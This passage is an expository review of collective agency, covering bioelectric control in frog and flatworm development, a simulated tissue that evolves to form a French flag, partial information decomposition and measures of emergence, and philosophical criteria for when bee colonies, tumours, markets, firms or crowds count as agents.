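This case challenges the claim that cell groups have no controller. Changing a few cells changes how a large population behaves at a distance, but no one has shown that changing the population affects those few cells. We would expect a leader to have this kind of one-way influence.

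Even so, the instructor cells may not be a full central controller, because they may not hold the goal. Their signal seems to do little more than switch behaviour on or off in pigment cells, which can already grow branches and invade tissue. The instructor cells can therefore control whether this happens without specifying how. It is also odd to call a cancer-like state the goal of the tissue. If the normal voltage of the instructor cells keeps pigment cells in check, however, the instructor cells may help to maintain a healthy setpoint, and it would be fair to call them a partial controller. Testing this would require disturbing the pigment cells to see whether the instructor cells respond in a way that restores them, since without such feedback the instructor cells are only a switch.

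### Eyes in the wrong place

A small group of cells can also start an organ. In 2012 Pai and colleagues, again in Levin's laboratory, found that a cluster of cells in the future face of a frog embryo becomes strongly hyperpolarized before the eyes form. They changed the voltage of cells elsewhere by giving them genetic instructions for extra ion channels, and some of these embryos grew well-formed eyes far from the head.

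No one gave the embryo a plan for an eye's lens, retina and many types of cell, so the voltage change must have triggered an ability that the tissue already had. Similarly, a change of voltage led froglets to regrow lost legs in other experiments. Physics Today's *bioelectric signaling controls tissue shape and structure* notes that the applied change "contained no information about those structures".

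The Levin Lab describes voltage gradients both as carriers of information about shape and as a source of "low-complexity triggers". The eyes and legs are good evidence for triggers, but to show that voltage also carries information about shape, experimenters would need to vary the voltage pattern and get correspondingly varied anatomy. Flatworm experiments come closer to this than frog experiments, but so far the flatworm's voltage behaves like a switch with settings for no head, one head or two.

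McMillen and Levin emphasize that the altered cells recruit unaltered neighbours, which a trigger alone does not explain. Control passes from the few cells that start the eye to a larger group that builds it. In normal development, the young eye sends chemical signals that cause the skin above it to form a lens. Altered cells could recruit neighbours in the same way, without detecting that they are too few to build the eye themselves.

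Varying the number of altered cells could distinguish these possibilities. If the group is correcting towards an eye of a certain size, it should recruit fewer neighbours when it starts with more altered cells. If the altered cells simply signal to any cells nearby, more of them should recruit more neighbours and produce a larger eye.

Pezzulo and Levin also discuss tadpoles with eyes that experimenters had transplanted onto their tails. The tadpoles could learn from what these eyes detected, but that finding is about how a nervous system uses an unusual body, not how cells build an organ.

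### A simulation of growing goals

Cells may have first evolved to keep only themselves alive. Pio-Lopez and colleagues tried to simulate how a tissue of such cells could come to have a setpoint of its own. Their simulated tissue was a grid of cells that had to form three stripes, like a French flag. Each cell was red, white or blue depending on how much of a morphogen it contained. Cells could pass morphogen and a second signal, which the team called stress, to their neighbours through gap junctions. A small neural network, identical in every cell, controlled these exchanges. Over 250 generations of 350 tissues, the program kept and mutated the networks that made the best flags.

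All the cells started blue, so a third of them were already the right colour. After 100 steps, the evolved tissues averaged 94 per cent correct. When the team turned two columns of red cells white in one tissue at step 110, the tissue largely repaired them within ten steps, although tissues had been tested only up to step 100 during evolution. The tissues' goal-directed behaviour had limits. The same tissue could not recover when the team turned the whole red stripe white, and it eventually died. Evolved tissues also did less well from random starting patterns.

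Pio-Lopez and colleagues conclude that the cells' simple drive to maintain their energy scaled up into the tissue's goal of making a flag. How much that shows depends on what they built in:

- *The target.* Fitness was the percentage of cells whose colour matched the flag.
- *The payments.* Cells lost energy at every step and died without it. The program paid each cell according to how closely its whole stripe matched the target.
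- *The size error.* Each cell's network received the size of the connected group it belonged to, and the percentage by which that size differed from the correct size of a stripe.

The first is a reasonable stand-in for natural selection, which can favour embryos with a workable body. The other two are much less realistic, because no cell in a real embryo is known to receive food in proportion to how well a distant part of its organ is forming, or to receive a signal showing how far its organ is from the right size. During the tissue's lifetime, the simulation program compares the stripes with the flag and feeds the cells accordingly. Although no cell is a central controller, the program comes close to being one, because it contains the goal and directs the cells.

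The stress signal is also less generally important than the main example suggests. The team focused on a tissue in which stress mattered, and blocking the signal there reduced the match to 67 per cent. But of ten successful tissues, only that one died without stress, and three did better on average when the team suppressed it.

The simulated tissue sometimes began to remodel itself long after it had settled. To see whether real worms do the same, the team watched 181 flatworms that had regrown without heads after treatment with U0126. Over 18 weeks, 22 per cent changed shape, and 61 per cent of those, or about 13 per cent of all the worms, regained a normal one-headed body. A headless body is therefore not always final, which fits the idea of a setpoint that some worms return to late. But most did not return, and some of those that changed grew a head at the wrong end or an outgrowth with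 no head.

The late changes are also weak evidence that goals scale up as they did in the simulation, since a slow build-up of some head-promoting chemical could cause them too. A stronger version of the simulation would still select for good flags, but it would reward each cell only for its own condition and give it no information about the size of its stripe. If the tissue still repaired itself, the correction would have to come from exchanges between the cells.

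## Measuring whether a group does more than its members

Leonard and Levin's measure, the group's achievement minus what its members achieve alone, shows whether a group gains anything. It does not show whether the gain is the sum of separate contributions or comes from something that exists only in the combination. In a simulated tissue, anyone who reads the program can see what information each cell received, but researchers who study real groups usually have only a record of what the members did. Information theory offers a way to look in that record for the difference between the two kinds of gain.

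### Redundancy and synergy

Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Its usual unit is the bit, which is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss:

$$I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y\mid X)$$

Here $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about the outcome $Y$ before learning $X$, and $H(Y\mid X)$ is the average uncertainty that remains afterward. Suppose a bee swarm is equally likely to choose either of two sites. An observation that reveals which site it will choose provides 1 bit of information about the choice, and an unrelated observation provides none. Mutual information is also zero if the outcome never varies, because there is no uncertainty to remove.

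This quantity doesn't show how several sources divide the information between them. Liardi, Down and colleagues (2026), in *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition*, give the example of two letters. If one is encrypted and the other explains how to decrypt it, neither conveys the message alone. If both contain the same plain message, either letter is enough. In both cases, the two letters together convey the whole message.

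Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, proposed partial information decomposition to separate such cases. For two sources it has four terms:

$$I(X_1,X_2;Y) = \text{Red} + \text{Un}_1 + \text{Un}_2 + \text{Syn}$$

Redundancy, $\text{Red}$, is information about the outcome that each source carries on its own. Unique information, $\text{Un}_1$ or $\text{Un}_2$, is available from only one of them. Synergy, $\text{Syn}$, is available only from the two together. A single source therefore carries the redundancy plus its own unique information:

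$$I(X_1;Y) = \text{Red} + \text{Un}_1, \qquad I(X_2;Y) = \text{Red} + \text{Un}_2$$

The exclusive-or of two fair coin flips is 1 if the coins differ and 0 if they match. Seeing only one coin gives 0 bits of information about the outcome, which is still equally likely to be 0 or 1 because it depends on the other coin. The redundant and unique information from each coin therefore add up to zero, and since neither can be negative, both are zero. The two coins together determine the outcome, so they provide 1 bit of information, all of it synergy.

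If both parts copy the same coin flip and the outcome is that flip, each part alone gives 1 bit about the outcome, and the two together also give only 1 bit. Neither part adds anything to the other, so there is no unique information or synergy, and the whole bit is redundancy.

### Where the definitions disagree

The decomposition has four unknowns, but mutual information supplies only three equations, so researchers have to add a definition, usually of redundancy. Liardi and colleagues count at least 19 approaches and no consensus on the best one. Van Santen, Rosseel and Marinazzo (2026), in *Between Hi-Fi and MMI*, derive the range of answers that is possible if no term may be negative. Applied to five simple cases, their result gives these values in bits:

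| Outcome | Each source alone | Both together | Redundancy | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether two coins differ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| One coin that both sources copy | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Whether two coins are both heads | 0.311 | 0.811 | 0 to 0.311 | 0.189 to 0.5 |
| A record of both coins | 1 | 2 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| A coin that two independent observers each report with 90% accuracy | 0.531 | 0.742 | 0.320 to 0.531 | 0 to 0.211 |

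The record of both coins has caused much of the dispute. The coins are independent, so each seems to contribute its own unique bit. Williams and Beer's original measure instead gives 1 bit of redundancy, because it compares only how much information the sources carry, not whether it is the same information. Some researchers defend that answer. One could just as well call the record's four possible values A, B, C and D, and with those names it is less obvious that the coins share nothing.

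The example of the two observers is more relevant to groups. The observers never interact, but together they are more informative than either alone because their errors are independent. Under one definition, none of that gain is synergy, but 0.211 bits of it is synergy under minimum mutual information (MMI), which defines redundancy as the information carried by the less informative source. So whether a crowd guessing the weight of an ox has synergy can depend on the definition.

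Rearranging the equations shows why the two quantities rise together:

$$\text{Syn} = I(X_1,X_2;Y) - I(X_1;Y) - I(X_2;Y) + \text{Red}$$

Each extra bit of redundancy adds a bit of synergy, so MMI, which gives the highest redundancy possible, also gives the highest synergy. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) applies these methods to language models playing a number-guessing game and describes MMI as making synergy estimates more conservative. Van Santen and colleagues show that, among definitions without negative terms, MMI makes the estimates less conservative.

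With three sources, some reasonable requirements for a decomposition contradict one another. *Structural Impossibility of Antichain-Lattice Partial Information Decomposition* (2026) gives an example with two tossed coins, a third coin set to their exclusive-or, and an outcome that records all three. Any two of the coins are independent, so if independent coins share no information, each coin's bit needs its own term. That makes 3 bits, but the first two coins determine the third, so there are only 2 bits to divide. MMI avoids the contradiction by counting 1 bit as redundant among the coins, even though any two are independent. *Multivariate Partial Information Decomposition* (2025) constructs two systems that agree on every term but differ in their total information.

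*Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition* (2025) proves that another three properties cannot all hold: that no term is negative, that relabelling the outcomes changes nothing, and that information about a two-part outcome can be added up one part at a time. Every definition must therefore lack some property that looks reasonable, so better mathematics is unlikely to produce one that everyone accepts.

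### Predicting the group's future

Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2020), in *Reconciling emergences*, used the decomposition to define emergence. A feature of the whole is emergent, in their sense, if it helps to predict the system's future in a way that no single part does. Their practical test avoids the dispute over redundancy because it needs only ordinary mutual information:

$$\Psi = I(V_t;V_{t+1}) - \sum_{k=1}^{n} I(X_{k,t};V_{t+1})$$

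Here $V_t$ is some feature of the whole group at time $t$, such as its average position, and $X_{k,t}$ is the state of member $k$. The first term measures how well the feature's present value predicts its next value. The sum adds up how well the state of each of the $n$ members, taken alone, predicts that next value.

Suppose ten coins change at random every second, except that 90 per cent of the time an even number of heads stays even and an odd number stays odd. If $V$ is whether the number of heads is even, its present value gives 0.53 bits of information about its next value. No single coin helps predict the next value of $V$, so $\Psi$ is also 0.53 bits.

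Now suppose ten birds fly left or right, and nine of them instantly copy a leader, which keeps its direction from one second to the next 90 per cent of the time. The flock's present direction again gives 0.53 bits about its next direction, but so does each bird's present direction. The formula subtracts this same information ten times, once for each bird, so $\Psi$ is 0.53 minus ten times 0.53, or about −4.8.

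This flock has no synergy, so a negative score is the right result, but redundancy can also make the score negative when synergy exists. Suppose three members each hold one coin copied from a leader and one private coin. The leader's coin never changes, and the number of heads among the private coins always stays even or always stays odd. If $V$ records the leader's coin and whether that number is even or odd, the group predicts 2 bits about its own future. Each member predicts 1 bit, from its copy of the leader's coin. $\Psi$ is therefore 2 − 3 = −1, despite 1 bit of synergy in the private coins. A negative score is thus inconclusive, although a positive one is enough to establish emergence in Rosas and colleagues' sense.

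If all $n$ members share some information, the formula subtracts it $n$ times instead of once. The first correction in *Improved estimators of causal emergence for large systems* (Sas, Rosas and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds back $n-1$ times the shared amount. In the examples above, this raises the value for the leader's flock from −4.8 to 0 and the value for the group with private coins from −1 to 1.

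Sas and colleagues tried it on a simulation of ten birds that head for the flock's centre, align with their neighbours and avoid the nearest one. They used the flock's centre of mass as $V$. When they switched avoidance off, the birds circled in a rigid formation, and the correction raised their score from −1.39 to 0.66. In six recordings of ten real sweetfish in a tank, it raised the average score from about 0 to 0.98.

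The fish result depends heavily on how one measures shared information. Sas and colleagues used MMI, which gives the highest possible value for shared information, so this first correction could not have produced a score above 0.98. A definition under which the ten fish shared no information would leave the score at about 0.

A positive score does not require interaction either. In *Simple physical systems as a reference for multivariate information dynamics*, Liardi, Sas and colleagues (2025) found that the centre of mass of particles moving at random along a line can count as emergent even if the particles do not influence one another. Their formulas give about 1 bit for ten independent particles that have each taken ten steps. The average position depends on all ten particles, and any one of them reveals little about it, so the "synergy" comes from taking an average. This may explain why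 simulated birds that avoided one another so strongly that they moved almost at random still scored 0.34. Running the same analysis on ten fish filmed in separate tanks would show how much of the school's score comes from interaction.

### Should claims of emergence require a measure?

AI researchers often describe a system as "emergent" or "more than the sum of its parts" because it performs well. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, object that such claims have no shared criterion, so nobody can compare or properly dispute them. As a minimum requirement, they propose that a system's behaviour is emergent only if the system carries synergy about outcomes that matter for its task. The same requirement would apply to the components of one language model, to a team of AI agents and to a person working with an AI.

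They recommend three tests. The practical one is $\Psi$. Another, "emergence capacity", measures how much two members' present states reveal about the pair's future only when taken together, then takes the median over all pairs. It doesn't require choosing a feature $V$ for the whole group. The most rigorous test checks whether $V$ has unique information about the future that no single part has, but it is often impractical because it requires detailed statistics on every part.

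Riedl and Rosas answer the objection that simpler measures would be enough by arguing that these often confuse synergy with redundancy. They let researchers use the decomposition as a framework for reasoning about other evidence, without requiring a full calculation. This makes the proposal easier to adopt but can also weaken it. In one of their examples, people working with an AI improved even on questions that the AI could not answer alone. Riedl and Rosas argue that the AI carried almost no information of its own about success on these questions, so most of the improvement must be synergy.

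This argument has a gap. If the variable for the AI records whether the AI can answer alone, the variable never changes on these questions, so it cannot contribute synergy. If the variable records what the AI wrote, a wrong answer may still contain a useful hint, so the information it provides on its own need not be close to zero. The underlying study also estimated a decomposition directly and found positive synergy, which is better evidence than this argument.

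The proposal still improves on inferring emergence from good performance, provided that researchers state their definition of redundancy and check whether another definition changes the result. Riedl and Rosas ask researchers to do both and to run the same analysis on shuffled data, which would help expose synergy that comes from chance or averaging.

### Efficient synergy and robust redundancy

More synergy can make a group less robust. If ten members all copy one bit, the bit survives even if nine of them fail. If each member instead holds a coin, and the bit is stored as whether the number of heads is even or odd, losing any one member destroys it. Riedl and Rosas describe this as a trade-off in which redundancy makes a system robust and synergy makes it efficient.

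The efficiency comes from the number of possible combinations. Ten coins contain 1,013 different groups of two or more, and for each group, some outcome could depend on whether the number of heads is even. But ten coins hold at most 10 bits in total, so these combinations are mostly different ways of using the same information.

As evidence that synergy is fragile, Riedl and Rosas cite work by Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues on attention heads, the components of a language model that combine information from different parts of a text. Disabling highly synergistic heads harmed performance on complex tasks far more than disabling redundant ones. An ant colony, by contrast, usually survives the loss of any one member, which suggests that it relies largely on redundancy.

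Riedl and Rosas also infer that a group needs differences between its members to produce synergy, since perfect clones in the same state can only repeat one another. The members can still be of the same kind. For example, two identical coins can produce synergy through an exclusive-or if they land independently.

### Groups too large to decompose

The number of terms grows extremely fast as members are added, because every combination of members can share information with every other. There are 4 terms for two members, 18 for three, 166 for four, 7,579 for five and 7,828,352 for six. Researchers therefore tend to analyse pairs or triplets and report a typical value.

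This can miss the kind of synergy that would make a large group interesting. In the example of ten coins whose number of heads tends to stay even or stay odd, any nine coins carry no information about whether the next number of heads will be even, so analyzing every pair and triplet would find nothing. $\Psi$ detects the pattern, but only if someone has already thought to check whether the number of heads is even.

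### Synergy without a goal

An exclusive-or gate, one of the simplest parts of a computer, has one bit of synergy but no goal. The Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on or off according to their neighbours, is a more complex example. Rosas and colleagues set two moving patterns on a collision course in a grid of 225 cells, and used the types of pattern present at the start to predict which types would be left 1,000 steps later. $\Psi$ was 0.58, although nothing in the grid adjusts its behaviour to reach a particular result.

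A group can also have a goal without synergy. If nine robots copy the movements of a tenth that steers towards a charging station, all ten will get there, and if someone pushes the leader off course, they will all head for the station again. Each robot's position provides the same information as the group's position, so the information is entirely redundant.

Synergy alone therefore cannot show that a group is an agent. It describes how information is spread across the members, but evidence of a goal has to come from how the group responds when someone blocks its path or changes the information it receives.

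## When a group counts as an agent

When nine robots copy a tenth that steers towards a charging station, we would naturally say that the tenth robot has the goal and the others follow it. Calling the whole group an agent is a stronger claim, because it means that the goal belongs to the group. Philosophers, biologists and economists have proposed several criteria for group agency, which lead to different conclusions even about familiar groups. Five cases show how the criteria differ: a bee colony, a tumour and its host, a market, a firm, and a crowd leaving a stadium.

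### Four concepts of agent

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "agent". Okasha separates four concepts, of which the first is the weakest and the last the most demanding:

- A *minimal agent* does things, as opposed to having things done to it. A rat that moves its paw towards a lever is acting in this sense, but a rat whose paw a scientist moves is not. The immediate cause has to lie inside the agent.
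- An *intelligent agent*, a concept from AI research, senses its environment and changes its behaviour in response. A thermostat qualifies.
- A *rational agent*, a concept from economics, chooses consistently enough to look as if it is pursuing a single goal. If it picks A over B and B over C, for example, it also picks A over C.
- An *intentional agent* acts because of its beliefs, desires and intentions.

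All five cases pass the two weaker tests. For example, a stadium crowd flows towards another gate if stewards close one, and the market price of coffee rises after a frost.

Consistent choice is harder for groups. Suppose three directors of a firm rank three projects from best to worst. The first ranks them A, B, C; the second B, C, A; and the third C, A, B. Two of the three then prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so the board's majority preferences are circular even though each director's are consistent. Markets have a related problem. Economists showed in the 1970s that the combined demand of many rational buyers need not resemble that of a single rational buyer.

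Of the five groups, only the firm has a serious claim to be an intentional agent. That claim depends on whether a firm can have beliefs that are more than a summary of its members' beliefs.

### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett would start by taking what he calls the intentional stance towards the group, which means assuming that it is rational, working out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predicting that it will act accordingly. As Okasha explains, Dennett thinks the only question is whether this stance is useful, and that it is a mistake to ask whether the behaviour really comes from beliefs and desires. Okasha thinks Dennett may be right that no sharp line separates real intentions from apparent ones, but that there can still be clear cases of each.

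The stance works fairly well for a bee swarm. Someone who assumes that the swarm wants a roomy cavity with a small entrance can usually predict which site it will choose without knowing about the dances. The stance predicts timing less well. Swarms took longer to settle on one of five identical boxes than to accept a single box, and only someone who knows about the quorum can explain the delay.

The stance leaves open whether a goal belongs to the group or only to its members. "The crowd wants to get out" is a good prediction about a stadium crowd, but so is "everyone in it wants to get out". It would be reasonable to credit a group with a goal only if doing so predicts something that the members' own goals do not. The swarm meets this condition better than the crowd does, because most scouts have seen too few sites to have a preference among them all.

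### Three judges and a contract

List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, ask how a group can form its own judgments. They start from a problem that legal scholars had noticed in courts. Three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. By law, the defendant is liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it.

| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
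|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Judge 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge is consistent, but a majority accepts each premise and a majority rejects the conclusion that follows from them. The defendant is therefore not liable if the court votes only on the conclusion, but liable if it votes on the premises and derives the conclusion.

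List and Pettit prove that this problem extends beyond majority voting. No rule can guarantee that a group's judgments are consistent, include whatever follows from them and settle every question if the rule must also work for any consistent views the members hold, give every member equal weight and treat all propositions alike.

The example of the three judges shows why. If all members and all propositions count equally, the same number of votes must be enough to accept any proposition. Each of these three propositions has two votes: there was a valid contract, there was a breach, and there were not both. The group must therefore accept all three, which contradict each other, or none of them.

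1. If two votes are enough, the court accepts all three propositions, which contradict one another.
2. If two votes are not enough, the court rejects all three. Since it has rejected "not both", it must accept "both" in order to settle the question. But "both" implies that there was a valid contract, which the court has rejected.

In 1951, Kenneth Arrow proved a similar theorem about ranking options, but List and Pettit explain in a 2004 companion paper that it does not apply straightforwardly to connected judgments. Mongin's *Judgment Aggregation* (2018) describes List and Pettit's result as the first of a long list.

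A group can avoid this problem by giving up one of the demands. Its members can talk until their views vary less, leave some questions open, let one person decide, or vote on the premises and accept whatever conclusion follows. Groups that have to stand by earlier decisions face the same problem over time. A political party might vote in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence. If most of its members then vote in September against cutting anything else, its budget may not add up.

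A group that derives its conclusion from majority votes on the premises can commit itself to something that no member supports. List and Pettit imagine three employees deciding whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety device. They agree that they should do so only if the danger is serious, the device works and the loss of pay is bearable. Each employee doubts a different premise, so all three oppose the sacrifice, but a two-to-one majority accepts each premise. If they follow the majority on each premise, they will buy the device.

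A group's judgment on a question therefore cannot always be inferred from its members' views on that question. In later work, List and Pettit treat a group as an agent in its own right if it keeps its judgments and goals consistent in some such way and acts on them. A firm can do this, but a market or a stadium crowd has no procedure for forming judgments. A bee swarm also fits this definition poorly, because it settles one question and draws no further conclusions from the answer.

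One can correctly object that the members' votes on the premises, together with the rule, completely determine the result. Nothing in the theorem points to a further cause. But List and Pettit do rule out the simpler view that "the court believes the defendant is liable" just means that most of the judges believe it.

Even that conclusion depends on members voting honestly on the premises. Judge 1, who thinks the defendant is not liable, could secure that verdict by denying that there was a valid contract. If members often vote this way, the group's judgment will follow their wishes about the conclusion after all. Researchers could test this by checking whether committee members change their votes on the premises when they learn what conclusion those votes will produce.

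### Self-maintaining organization

Another approach, based on living things, counts a system as an agent if its parts maintain one another and its actions help to keep that organization going. A bee's gut supplies the nutrients that keep her wings working, and her wings take her to the food that her gut needs. By contrast, water in a sealed bottle in the sun evaporates, condenses and runs back down, but this cycle does not maintain the glass or the sunlight it depends on. This approach also identifies the system's goal as its own continued existence.

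Japyassú, Neco and Nunes-Neto (2021), in *Minimal Organizational Requirements for the Ascription of Animal Personality to Social Groups*, apply this approach to insects. Biologists often say that a colony has a personality if its behaviour differs consistently from that of other colonies. Japyassú and colleagues object that by this standard the Homeostat, a simple electronic device that returns to a stable state when disturbed, would have one too, since differently adjusted Homeostats recover at consistently different speeds. They set three requirements instead:

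- The group must contain at least two self-organized structures that depend on each other.
- Its processing of information must not simply follow the pace of its members' interactions or of outside events.
- Something at the level of the group must be able to correct the decision process when it goes wrong.

House-hunting honeybees meet the first requirement, because groups of scouts for rival sites affect one another through stop signals. They fail the second because information moves through a swarm only as fast as bees meet, whereas nerve signals can coordinate distant parts of a body because they travel much faster than its metabolism changes. Japyassú and colleagues also find no group-level regulation in the swarm. Rock ants fail all three requirements, and none of the seven insect processes the researchers compared meets them all.

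These verdicts concern particular activities, but there is a stronger case that a whole colony maintains itself. The workers feed the queen, and her eggs become the next workers. A firm's staff similarly earn the money that pays them, but the firm relies on courts and a currency that it does not maintain. Animals also rely on things they do not make, such as oxygen, so how much a system has to provide for itself is partly a matter of judgment. The stadium crowd clearly does not maintain itself, since it has to disperse to reach its goal.

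### The cognitive light cone

Levin and Resnik (2026) require much less in *Mind Everywhere*. They count any system that can promote a goal as an agent, and it needs only some persistence in the face of difficulty and some ability to reach the goal from different starting points. By this definition, a thermostat is an agent but a piece of granite is not. Agents differ in their "cognitive light cone", the region of space and time in which events can prompt the system to take corrective action. A thermostat's cone covers a room at the present moment, while a firm planning a factory may respond to events on another continent or to forecasts for the next decade.

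A group counts as an agent, on this account, if its parts work together well enough to pursue goals that differ from their own in scale or problem space. A honeybee colony fits this description well because it stores honey for a winter that most of its summer workers will not live to see. A stadium crowd is a poor fit because its goal, if it has one, extends no further than the stadium, while one of its members may be planning to catch a train and be at work the next morning. In cancer, a cell that stops responding to its neighbours is left with only the small goals of a single cell.

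Levin and Resnik count corporations as agents and suggest that their approach could also apply to economies. A market is a plausible case. It registers scarcity through prices, and it can do so wrongly. A false report of frost can raise the price of coffee when the harvest is fine, much as a candle near the sensor can make a thermostat register the wrong room temperature. The price also tends to move until supply matches demand, although few traders intend this. Matching supply and demand is a goal only in the weak sense, and it leaves open whether the market aims at anyone's welfare.

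The cone is hard to measure. Levin and Resnik hold that a goal exists whenever tools such as control theory and behavioural science allow good prediction and control, and that recognizing an agent depends partly on the observer. Their view is close to Dennett's, and it leaves room to disagree about where a cone ends. *Biological agency* goes further and calls biological agency a concept without a research programme.

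### Giving up a short-term gain

Watson (2023), in *Agency, Goal-Directed Behavior, and Part-Whole Relationships in Biological Systems*, asks whether a whole is more of an agent than its parts, rather than trying to separate agents from non-agents. A ball rolling down a slope stops at the first dip, even if there is lower ground beyond it. Something that climbs out in the right direction must have information that the local slope does not supply. Watson allows that even momentum provides a little of this information, because the ball's speed is a crude record of the slope so far.

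The parts' own goals determine what counts as lower ground for a group, so nobody has to choose a goal for the group. Suppose that three clerks use an old filing system and each finishes one job an hour. With a new system each would finish two, but none of them can finish anything unless all three use the same system. If they switch one at a time, their combined hourly output drops from 3 to 0, stays at 0 after the second switch, and rises to 6 after the third. No clerk gains by switching first. An arrangement that gets them through the changeover makes them better at what they were already trying to do, so by Watson's criterion the group is more of an agent with the arrangement than without it.

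Watson and Levin (2023), in *The collective intelligence of evolution and development*, add that a group looks more like an individual the more it can divert its members from short-term self-interest to a long-term collective interest. Tumour cells instead follow their short-term self-interest, multiplying now and dying with the host later. People who push at a stadium gate may each gain a place but slow everyone down. In a market, most trades benefit both sides immediately, so traders resolve many conflicts without first sacrificing their short-term interests.

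The origin of the arrangement may also matter. If a consultant told the clerks to change over, the useful knowledge was the consultant's. Watson considers restricting the criterion to systems that can acquire their organization themselves, and describes how this might happen. Occasional shocks disturb a network of parts with conflicting demands, and after each shock the network settles into a compromise. Each time, the connections between parts in compatible states grow slightly stronger. The network tends to reach good compromises more easily than bad ones, so it gradually becomes better at finding them, although nothing scores the results for the network as a whole.

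The criterion depends heavily on which goals we attribute to the parts, as Watson acknowledges. In a review of Okasha's *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), Birch describes a Brazilian ant, *Forelius pusillus*, whose workers close the nest at dusk. Some of them seal it from the outside and die in the cold. The colony has made those ants worse off if a worker's goal is to survive, but it may have helped them if her goal is to pass on her genes through her relatives.

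### Cancer, worker eggs and unity of purpose

Okasha's own condition for treating an organism as an agent is unity of purpose, which depends on how well the organism contains conflicts of this kind. Even ordinary animals have some internal conflict. In the fruit fly *Drosophila pseudoobscura*, some males carry an X chromosome with genes that destroy sperm bearing a Y chromosome. These males produce far fewer sperm, but all the surviving sperm carry that X. Organisms have evolved ways to suppress most such conflict, including a fair division of chromosomes among eggs and sperm, and programmed cell death. Okasha argues that biologists can usually treat an organism as an agent because this suppression works so well.

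In cancer, some cells stop serving the same end as the rest of the body. The tumour cells that divide and survive best leave the most descendants within the body, even though they harm it. The host remains an agent because most of its traits still serve a common end. The tumour is a weaker candidate for agency because its own cells compete with one another.

A bee colony has a similar conflict over males. Male bees develop from unfertilized eggs, so a worker can have sons without mating. On average, half of her genes turn up in her own son and a quarter in a son of the queen. For another worker's son, the figure is three eighths if that worker has the same father and one eighth if she does not. If the queen has mated equally with ten males, the average is

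$$\tfrac{1}{10}\cdot\tfrac{3}{8} + \tfrac{9}{10}\cdot\tfrac{1}{8} = 0.15$$

A worker would pass on more of her genes through her own sons (0.5) than through the queen's (0.25), and fewest through other workers' sons (0.15). This helps to explain why workers eat one another's eggs. The colony ends up raising the queen's sons, although they are each worker's second choice.

Biologists and philosophers disagree about whether enforced cooperation of this kind is enough to make a group an agent. Strassmann and Queller (2007), in *Insect Societies as Divided Organisms*, call social insects the most obvious exception to the rule that members of a group work at cross-purposes. According to Birch, Okasha accepts groups as agents only where something suppresses natural selection among their members. Multicellular organisms meet this condition and advanced insect societies may, but most animal groups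 do not. Twyman and Gardner (2026) discuss an earlier and stricter mathematical theory, whose argument for group-level adaptation holds only where selection within the group has disappeared completely. They point out that this theory treats all members as interchangeable, whereas Wheeler used "superorganism" for colonies with queens and workers.

Wilson, in another review of *Agents and Goals in Evolution*, objects that unity comes in degrees. People often have conflicting aims and are still agents, so some disunity alone cannot disqualify a group. He mentions Okasha's example of *Melipona*, a genus of stingless bees that may fail the unity condition. Many more of their female larvae become queens than a colony can use, and the workers kill most of the surplus. A research project supported by the John Templeton Foundation goes further than Wilson. It starts from the premise that real organisms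 are not unified agents and that some internal diversity is essential to them.

Wilson's point seems right, and it makes unity of purpose more useful as a scale than as a threshold. Honeybees, whose workers raise very few of one another's sons, would then rank above *Melipona*. But a high rank would not be enough to make a group an agent. Birch notes that the parts of a watch serve a single purpose, yet nobody calls a watch an agent, so he also looks for flexible behaviour.

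### The five cases compared

The criteria give roughly the following results. Many of the entries extend a criterion to groups that its proponents do not discuss.

| Criterion | Bee colony | Tumour and host | Market | Firm | Stadium crowd |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal or intelligent agent | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rational agent | Roughly | Host only | Not in general | If its rules keep it consistent | Hardly applies |
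| Intentional agent | No | Host only, if it has beliefs | No | Disputed | No |
| Unity of purpose | Nearly | Damaged | No | Partly | Same aim, but rivals for the exit |
| Intentional stance | Mostly useful | Useful for the host | Sometimes useful | Useful | Adds little |
| List and Pettit | Poor fit | No | No | Yes | No |
| Self-maintenance | Yes, as a whole | Host only | Partly | Partly | No |
| Cognitive light cone | Larger than a bee's | Tumour's smaller than host's | Perhaps a modest goal of its own | Often larger than a member's | Smaller than a member's |
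| Watson | Depends on the workers' goals | Tumour makes it worse | Weakly | Often | Rarely |

The bee colony and the firm are the best candidates for agency, the colony because it has more unity than most firms, and the firm because it can hold a set of connected judgments and revise them. The weakest concepts of agency are of little use for distinguishing between groups, because even the crowd satisfies them.

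### Whether an agent needs a central controller

None of these criteria requires a central controller. The slides of a 2010 Lakatos Award lecture at the LSE list relatedness, division of labour, policing and randomization as ways to align individual and group interests. None of these depends on a controller either. For example, honeybee workers police one another, and the fair division of chromosomes works like a lottery in which no gene can improve its odds.

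What Mongin calls the canonical theorem applies to a group that votes on closely connected questions, decides each one solely by the votes on that question, and respects unanimous votes. Such a group can be sure of consistent judgments only if one member is a dictator, whose views always become the group's. A group can avoid needing a dictator by deriving some answers from others, as the court does when it votes on the premises.

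Japyassú and colleagues come closest to requiring a controller because they require something that corrects the group's decisions, but a changing set of members could do this. *Agency as Internal Control* (Babcock and McShea, 2024) also ties agency to control within a hierarchy. If the controlling level is a larger structure that contains the parts, it is not a central controller either, because it is not one of the parts.

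A central controller may even weaken the case for calling a group an agent. If a chief executive makes every decision and the staff carry them out, it may be more accurate to call the executive the agent and the firm a tool, as with the robot that the other nine copy. The case for the firm is stronger if it returns to the same policy after a new executive takes over. Changing the leader and watching what the group does is an informal test of whose goal it is, and a formal causal definition of a collective agent is meant to make such tests exact.

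## A causal test for collective agents

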